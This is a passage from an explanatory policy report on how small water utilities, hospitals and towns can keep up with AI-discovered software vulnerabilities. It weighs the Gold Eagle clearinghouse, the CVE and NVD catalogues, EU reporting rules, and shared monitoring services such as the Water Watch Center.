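Gold Eagle overlaps with private efforts too. Within about a month, the Linux Foundation had launched Akrites to coordinate disclosure, Chainguard had launched Athena to manage findings, and IBM and Red Hat had started selling fixes through Lightwell. With several clearinghouses to choose from, someone who finds a vulnerability may report it to more than one, creating the duplicate reports that clearinghouses are supposed to remove.

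Moussouris nevertheless thinks Gold Eagle could be valuable if the government runs and funds it well. She recommends starting with known flaws, to expose weak procedures before new discoveries overwhelm them. She would also measure repair times now, so that people can later tell whether the programme helped. She wants governments to fund open-source maintainers and consider holding commercial software makers liable for flaws.

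No official seems to have answered her directly, but some statements are relevant to her objections. In August CISA described Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for receiving, validating and deduplicating AI-enabled reports. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA means it to supplement private vulnerability management, not replace it. These claims are more modest than those the White House made in July, and others would still have to do most of the repair work.

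Staffing is a harder problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told the same outlet that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) describes how CISA replaced the reporting platform, VINCE, on 17 September with a version that it hosts and manages itself. The new version automates part of publishing advisories, but people still have to settle disputed reports and persuade unresponsive manufacturers to reply.

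Other specialists disagree about which functions are worth having. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks worries about validation are out of date because companies have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. The curl team's experience in November is evidence against this. Lorenc sees more value in the government telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it, which is also what small operators most need.

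### What happened to the older catalogues

If many defenders rely on one clearinghouse, its failure affects them all. The CVE catalogue, run by the non-profit MITRE, came close to failing in 2025. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment.

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only if the flaw has a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear advice on what to do. Without new CVE numbers, this catalogue, the short list that suits small operators best, would gradually have gone out of date.

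The catalogue was still running in late 2026, and debate had moved from whether it would survive to how good it was. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) covers a September white paper on improving the data. Experts objected that CISA had not released baseline measurements or dealt with software identifiers, which are standard names for products and versions. Identifiers matter to a small operator because a cheap tool can compare its equipment list with new CVE entries only if both use the same names, and otherwise a person has to do the matching.

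The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, adds such product names, along with severity scores, to CVE entries in its National Vulnerability Database. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, citing the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies, and a backlog of thousands of entries built up. It never fully caught up, and in April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry and began to prioritise flaws under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in other critical software. Flaws in a controller used mainly in small-town pump stations could meet none of these criteria.

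In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposed four structural changes for rebuilding the wider CVE system. The database's troubles began two years before Mythos Preview, when far fewer reports were arriving. Gold Eagle, which also has no announced budget of its own, could easily develop a similar backlog.

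The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, a month after the CVE scare, but a 2022 directive had required one before the scare. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the database and gives flaws European identifiers. Much of the information comes from the CVE catalogue, so the database could only partly replace that catalogue if it failed.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU to report a flaw in their products when they learn that attackers are exploiting it. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send a first warning to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. They must also tell affected users, who don't have to be members of any group to get the warning.

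From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to provide security updates for new products, normally for at least five years, with automatic installation by default where suitable. This may eventually matter more to small operators than any clearinghouse, because it deals with installing updates. But the rules won't apply to most equipment already sold.

### What a ranked list is worth

Suppose an operator receives 40 patches in a year, and attackers will exploit four of the flaws those patches fix. The table compares an operator who chooses patches at random with one who has a perfect list, which puts the four dangerous flaws at the top.

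| Patches the operator can install | Exploited flaws left open, random choice | Exploited flaws left open, perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The list helps most when the operator can install a few patches but not many. For an operator who can install four patches a year, it prevents 3.6 of the four exposures. It doesn't help an operator who can already install every patch or one who can't install any. A water utility may be able to install some patches on its office computers but none on its pumps, in which case it needs advice on workarounds for the pumps instead.

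Real lists are much less accurate. Moussouris is right that circumstances differ, but her objection applies more strongly to a hospital with a security team than to a town that would otherwise have to guess. A list could also allow for some local differences by giving two deadlines, for example one for devices reachable from the internet and one for all others.

A widely used national list would also show attackers which flaws defenders were leaving until last. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, attackers moved to those flaws. The clearinghouse could reduce this effect by revising the ranking often, but each revision would give part-time operators more to read.

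### Who gets the warning first

The order that created Gold Eagle mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in a clause about access to security tools and AI models, but its clause on the clearinghouse refers only to "operators of critical infrastructure". GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* stresses that success depends on companies trusting the system enough to share what they find. The companies with the most findings to share are large, so the government has a reason to keep them happy by giving them information early.

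Small water utilities are likely to hear about vulnerabilities from the clearinghouse through an intermediary. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says WaterISAC will share useful information with its members as it becomes available, and gives an address for members who want to apply to join Gold Eagle directly. Towns that belong to MS-ISAC may get similar alerts from it. A utility that belongs to neither has to wait for the public advisory.

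An early warning to large members makes outsiders easier to break into if it leaks or if the members' preparations delay the public patch, but not by itself. The PHP2Shell patches leaked a day early even though the PHP Foundation had concentrated on the largest web hosts.

Warning everybody early would make a leak almost certain. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and more than 99% with 5,000. Officials said in July that they were building a way to distribute findings without leaks, but better software can't stop recipients from repeating what they have read.

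A better approach would be to choose early recipients by how many others they can protect. A hundred large hospitals with advance notice can protect themselves, but a hundred web hosts, core banking providers and equipment contractors with 500 small customers each could protect 50,000 organisations, with the same risk of a leak. Those customers would not need to read the warning if their contracts made the supplier responsible for installing the fix.

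### A store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris warns that a clearinghouse gives attackers an attractive target. "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" she asks.

Suppose 1,000 maintainers each know of one unpatched flaw, and each has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen. Thieves would then get ten flaws a year on average. If a clearinghouse also held all 1,000 and had only a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach, the average would rise by five, because the maintainers would still have their own copies. A breach would give thieves all 1,000 at once. Small operators would suffer most, since software makers would rush out hundreds of patches together and operators who are slow to install them would still be working through them months later.

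Governments have lost such secrets before. The exploit that spread WannaCry through English hospitals came from the NSA, which has a consulting role in Gold Eagle. Moussouris points out that access keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public GitHub repository for six months. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, and in November 2026 a cyber incident hit the department's financial-crimes bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident has no known link to Gold Eagle.

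Moussouris recommends strict limits on who can see the data, systems that trust no user or device automatically, and a plan for responding to a breach. The EU's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This limits the danger of a breach, because a thief who stole the reports would learn about flaws that at least one other attacker already knew.

Processing reports faster also reduces how many a thief could steal. A clearinghouse that receives 3,000 reports a week and keeps each for ten weeks has 30,000 in its files at any time. If it passed them on and deleted the details within two weeks, it would have at most 6,000. Having too few analysts would therefore slow Gold Eagle down and increase the harm a theft could do.

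## Would shared security services close the gap?

A ranked list of vulnerabilities doesn't help a utility where nobody has time to act on it. In a shared service, one team does security work for many organisations, so each gets people as well as information.

### What one team can do for many

A small utility that watches its own network gets only the security it pays for. If many utilities share a team, one good effort protects all of them, which is close to the best-shot case. In the earlier example, a small defender with a stake of 10 and a cost of 2 per unit of effort accepts a 20% chance of failure. Suppose 100 such defenders share a team whose work protects them all equally. Their combined stake is 1,000, so adding effort is worth the cost until the chance of failure falls to 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Each defender then pays about 0.12, compared with 3.2 on its own.

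The real saving is smaller because each new customer adds some work. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes about five people, or $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. Suppose each utility adds $1,500 a year for software, connecting the utility to the service, and the time analysts spend on its alerts.

| Utilities sharing the team | Yearly cost per utility |
|---|---|
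| 1 | $501,500 |
| 100 | $6,500 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 45,000 | $1,511 |

The United States has about 45,000 community water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people. With these invented costs, one national team would cost about $68 million a year and five regional teams about $70 million. Most of the saving comes from the first thousand customers, so there is little financial reason to depend on a single provider.

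Some work has to stay at the plant. An outside team can watch a network, investigate a break-in remotely, host a town's email and billing, and install patches on its office computers. It doesn't know which pump has to start first, or that a valve shown as closed on the drawings has been open for years. Only the utility can decide when to stop a pump for a patch, and only someone on site can run the plant by hand during an attack.

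This limits how far sharing can narrow the gap. Suppose half of the small defender's 20% chance of failure comes from weaknesses that an outside team can fix. If the team fixed all of them, the small defender would still have a 10% chance of failure, which is ten times the large defender's 1% instead of twenty times.

### From volunteers to paid monitoring

The main American attempt to share security work among small water utilities began with volunteers. DEF CON Franklin, a project of the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago, sends security specialists to rural utilities. It started with six utilities in four states, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2024). By August 2026 it had recruited nearly 450 volunteers, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had sent only 27 of them, to 21 utilities, and was still working with six of those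 utilities.

The volunteers helped utilities change default passwords, turn on two-factor authentication, map their networks and write emergency plans. These steps address several of the weaknesses behind the July attacks. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in the small city of Wilder, Idaho, learned to use two-factor authentication and then taught officials from neighbouring cities to use it. Such accounts suggest the help was useful, but they don't show whether it prevented any break-ins.

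Some utilities dropped out when lead pipes or other urgent problems took up their time. The project also looked at the free services that security companies offered to water utilities and found that most were useless to small utilities. Jake Braun, the project's co-founder and a former White House cyber official, called these offers "free like a puppy". One kind required the utility to buy an expensive device, and another produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

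Braun concluded that volunteers alone could not reach enough utilities. Under his plan, regional security companies would report to a national hub (The Record, *Cyber volunteer effort for small water utilities announces new MSSP effort*). The hub, the Water Watch Center, opened on 7 August 2026. The National Rural Water Association runs it. This trade group's state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities. DEF CON Franklin pays the companies (Geller, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, 2026).

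Five companies take part, and utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people pay nothing. Volunteers first connect the utility to one of the companies, a step Braun told Channel Dive was among the most expensive. The company's software then monitors the utility's network. If it detects a possible attack or a vulnerability, the company alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer.

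The companies also pass what they learn to the Water Watch Center, which plans to share it with WaterISAC after removing details that identify a utility. This could help if attackers use the same method against many towns. In Bono's model, learning even 10% from warning signs elsewhere roughly halved the attacker's advantage from having ten separate targets.

The service is starting with detection, and Braun plans to add incident response and other help later. AI discovery adds most to the work of installing patches, which for now remains with the utility or a volunteer. If all 45,000 small systems joined, each of the 450 volunteers would look after 100 utilities. Giving each utility two days of help a year would take each volunteer 200 days.

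A shared patching service would help more with that part of the problem, especially for servers and firewalls that don't update automatically.

### What the monitoring can see

Unlike patching, monitoring can catch an intruder who uses a flaw nobody else knows about. The software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a billing computer that suddenly tries to log in to every other machine. Monitoring might have shortened the nine months that Volt Typhoon spent inside Littleton's systems.

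But it might have missed the attacks of July 2026, because software on an office computer can't detect an intruder who reaches a pump controller through the controller's own modem. In *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026), Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that monitoring can be valuable to these utilities, but "only if it has visibility into the operational environment".

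That visibility requires a sensor on the plant's own network, trained to recognize normal commands. A new password on a controller might be an attack or a contractor's routine work, and a remote analyst may have to phone the plant to find out. The Center for Internet Security's *Multiply Endpoint Security's Force at Your Public Utility* promotes a similar service that protects public bodies' individual computers and servers. The paper acknowledges that early detection of incidents in operational technology still needs work.

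Somebody also has to respond to the alert. Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," he said, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it." He was talking about government alerts and security assessments, but the same two employees would receive the Water Watch Center's reports.

A provider can solve part of this problem if the utility lets it disconnect an infected office computer without asking first. If the provider made a mistake, a clerk would lose a few hours of work. Wrongly disconnecting a pump controller could cut off the water, so few utilities are likely to let a provider do that without asking.

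### Who has joined and what it costs

By late November, nearly 100 utilities in 26 states had contacted the Water Watch Center, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the 45,000 that could join. At that pace, hearing from all of them would take about 130 years, though a new service's first few months are a poor guide to its growth.

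Some utilities that contacted the centre may also not have enrolled. Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) uses "signed up" in its headline, but its summary mentions only systems that "contacted" the centre. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) combines utilities that have expressed interest with those already getting help. The first systems are now monitored round the clock, but none of these accounts reports how many there are.

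According to Microsoft, 113 utilities submitted an interest form for the Cyber Readiness Institute's training pilot, 72 began the training and 43 finished it. If a shared security service lost utilities at the same rate, it would protect about 38 of every 100 that expressed interest. Monitoring may keep more of them because it takes less staff time than a course.

The centre's launch announcements don't give a cost per utility, so any national figure is a rough guess. With the invented costs above, five regional teams would cost $70 million a year. If sensors on plant networks raised the cost per utility from $1,500 to $10,000, the total would be about $450 million. Both totals are below the $600 million a year in the proposed Water Cyber Shield Act, and far below the $4.5 billion cost of a $100,000 specialist for every small system.

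Craigslist founder Craig Newmark provided the initial money, and in August Braun was waiting to hear about two large grants. He said the project had enough money for its current work but not enough to help tens of thousands of utilities. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," he told Channel Dive. Congress already pays the National Rural Water Association through the farm bill to help rural systems, and Braun wants Congress to increase that funding.

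Braun is raising money for his own project, and the numbers only partly support his case. A system in the smallest group serves about 570 people on average. At $2,000 a year, monitoring would cost about $3.50 per person, which most towns could add to their water bills. At $10,000, it would cost about $17.50 per person, or $100 per person in a village of 100. Federal money is therefore most important for the smallest systems and for monitoring the plants themselves. At the lower price, many other towns mainly need someone to arrange the service for them.

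### What happens when a funder leaves

A shared security service can stop being free when its main funder withdraws, as happened with MS-ISAC. MS-ISAC has served American states, towns, schools and public utilities since 2003, and federal money let it offer free membership to more than 18,000 organisations. The government cut its support in March 2025 and ended it that September. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership.

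For 2024, it reported detecting about 43,000 possible attacks and blocking 25 billion attempts to connect to harmful websites. One infected computer can try the same address thousands of times a day, so billions of blocked connections could represent far fewer prevented break-ins. These counts also can't show whether members suffered more break-ins after the funding ended.

EPA (2024) describes a medium-sized water system whose IT manager used MS-ISAC's free alerts, other free help and a state audit. The utility then separated its office network from its plant, set up off-site backups and took on a monitoring service. It already had an IT manager to do this work, which a system with two employees does not have.

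Since the change, a town that used to get these services free has had to pay for them every year, and for a time it couldn't use federal cybersecurity grants to do so. In its account of the water pilot, Microsoft criticises the funding cut because MS-ISAC gave hands-on help, which small utilities need more than they need additional guidance.

Newer offers to water utilities are also temporary. WaterISAC (2026) is giving small utilities 12 months of free membership. Project Watershed 250, the six-month Texas pilot, relies on services from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, as Axios reported in *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Federal officials plan to use what they learn from the pilot to decide whether to expand it. A utility that stops checking its own systems because it relies on free monitoring may be worse off than before when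 the monitoring ends.

A multi-year contract through a state would reduce this risk. A service could also keep a reserve large enough to give its customers a year's notice. Neither would replace a funder permanently, but that notice would give a town time to add the cost to its next budget.

### Hospitals, student clinics and hosted software

Microsoft's programme for rural hospitals has reached a much larger share of its sector. It began in June 2024, offering free security assessments, free training and discounts of up to 75% on security products. By March 2025, more than 550 of about 2,100 rural hospitals, roughly a quarter, had joined. Hospitals are easier to reach than water utilities because there are fewer of them, and many already have IT staff and use Microsoft's software.

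The programme's assessments give a hospital a list of weaknesses to fix, but the hospital's own staff still have to do much of the work. Microsoft estimated that basic improvements would cost $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital, or about $70 million to $75 million nationally. The cost per hospital is a small fraction of the $1.5 million in revenue that an average hospital loses in an attack, but the programme covers only part of that cost. The enrolment figures don't show whether participating hospitals had fewer break-ins.

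In university cybersecurity clinics, teams of students supervised by teachers examine the security of a small town, charity or health clinic and recommend improvements, usually over one term. Google has given more than $20 million to set up and expand these university clinics. They also train future specialists, which may eventually ease the staff shortage. But the students leave when the term ends, so a town can't rely on them if an urgent patch comes out during the holidays. Like Franklin's volunteers, they are better suited to one-off jobs such as listing equipment or replacing default passwords.

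Moving software to an online service hands over more of the work than any of these programmes does, because the supplier also installs the patches. AI discovery can therefore help a town that uses hosted software in the same way it helps small banks through their core providers.

Hosting works for email, billing and patient records, but a town's water pumps have to stay on site. Hosting therefore protects a small water utility's office systems much better than its water supply.

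### When the shared provider fails

An intruder who compromises a provider with access to a thousand networks can get into all of them. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software, which IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. The criminals locked files at up to 1,500 businesses, and a Swedish supermarket chain had to close hundreds of shops. Dutch researchers had already told Kaseya about one of the flaws, but the company was still preparing the patch when the attack happened.

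AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws in a shared security provider's tools, but also for the provider to find them first. Patching is simpler when a few providers do it instead of thousands of utilities. The risk is greatest between discovery and repair, when one unpatched tool exposes every customer.

Using several providers limits the damage, and in the earlier example five teams cost only $2 million more than one. But Kaseya's victims had dozens of different contractors that all used the same software. The five companies in the Water Watch Center would limit the damage from a shared failure only if they used different tools.

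Another option is to limit what the provider can do. Some plants send monitoring data through a one-way device that physically prevents anything from coming back. An intruder who takes over the provider can then see the plant's data but can't send commands to the plant. The provider can't install a patch or shut out an attacker through that connection either. A service that does more of a utility's work needs more access, so a break-in at the provider does more harm.

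The right amount of access therefore depends on the system. A provider can safely have broad control of an office computer that staff can restore from a backup. For pump controllers, one-way monitoring and a phone call to the operator would usually be safer, even if the response takes longer.

Sharing can still be safer overall than leaving each utility to manage alone. SektorCERT, the centre that Danish utilities share, detected the 2023 firewall attacks through sensors at its members' sites. Its staff could see the same attacks at several companies and help them respond. A single utility would have seen only its own part of the campaign, if it had noticed anything.

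### The utilities that never sign up

A voluntary service tends to attract organisations that already have someone to manage it. The Cyber Readiness Institute aimed its pilot at small and medium-sized utilities, but about a third of the participants served more than 10,000 people, compared with only about 9% of American community water systems. If the Water Watch Center's customers are the best-run small utilities, the center could widen the gap between them and the rest.

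The choice of recruiter matters. The institute called more than 1,100 utilities directly, but only a handful started the training. Water associations recruited most of the utilities that finished it. Braun told The Record that the rural water association had helped him gain access to a sector that distrusts outsiders, so basing the centre at the association was probably a good decision.

The pilot is weaker evidence for coaching. Microsoft reports completion rates of 76.7% for utilities with a coach and 23.3% for those without, but these can't be right. Sixty utilities had a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 utilities that finished in total. The percentages do match the shares of those 43 that had a coach (33) and that didn't (10). If Microsoft meant those shares, 10 of the 12 utilities without a coach finished, compared with 33 of the 60 with one. That wouldn't show that coaching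 is useless, because the 12 may have been more capable.

A state could reach more utilities by buying monitoring for all of them and letting them opt out. An adviser who already visits the plant could install the equipment, so the operator wouldn't have to fill in an application. States can also reward participation with credit towards licence renewal. New York gave wastewater operators four hours of credit for completing the institute's training.

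Some utilities would still refuse, and only a rule could change that. The National Rural Water Association would be an awkward partner in pushing for one, because groups like it have fought federal cybersecurity rules, arguing that they would raise water bills, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*. New York has addressed the cost objection by offering grants for the equipment its rules require. A free monitoring service could address the same objection to a rule that every plant must have someone watching its network, as long as the service had room for every plant.
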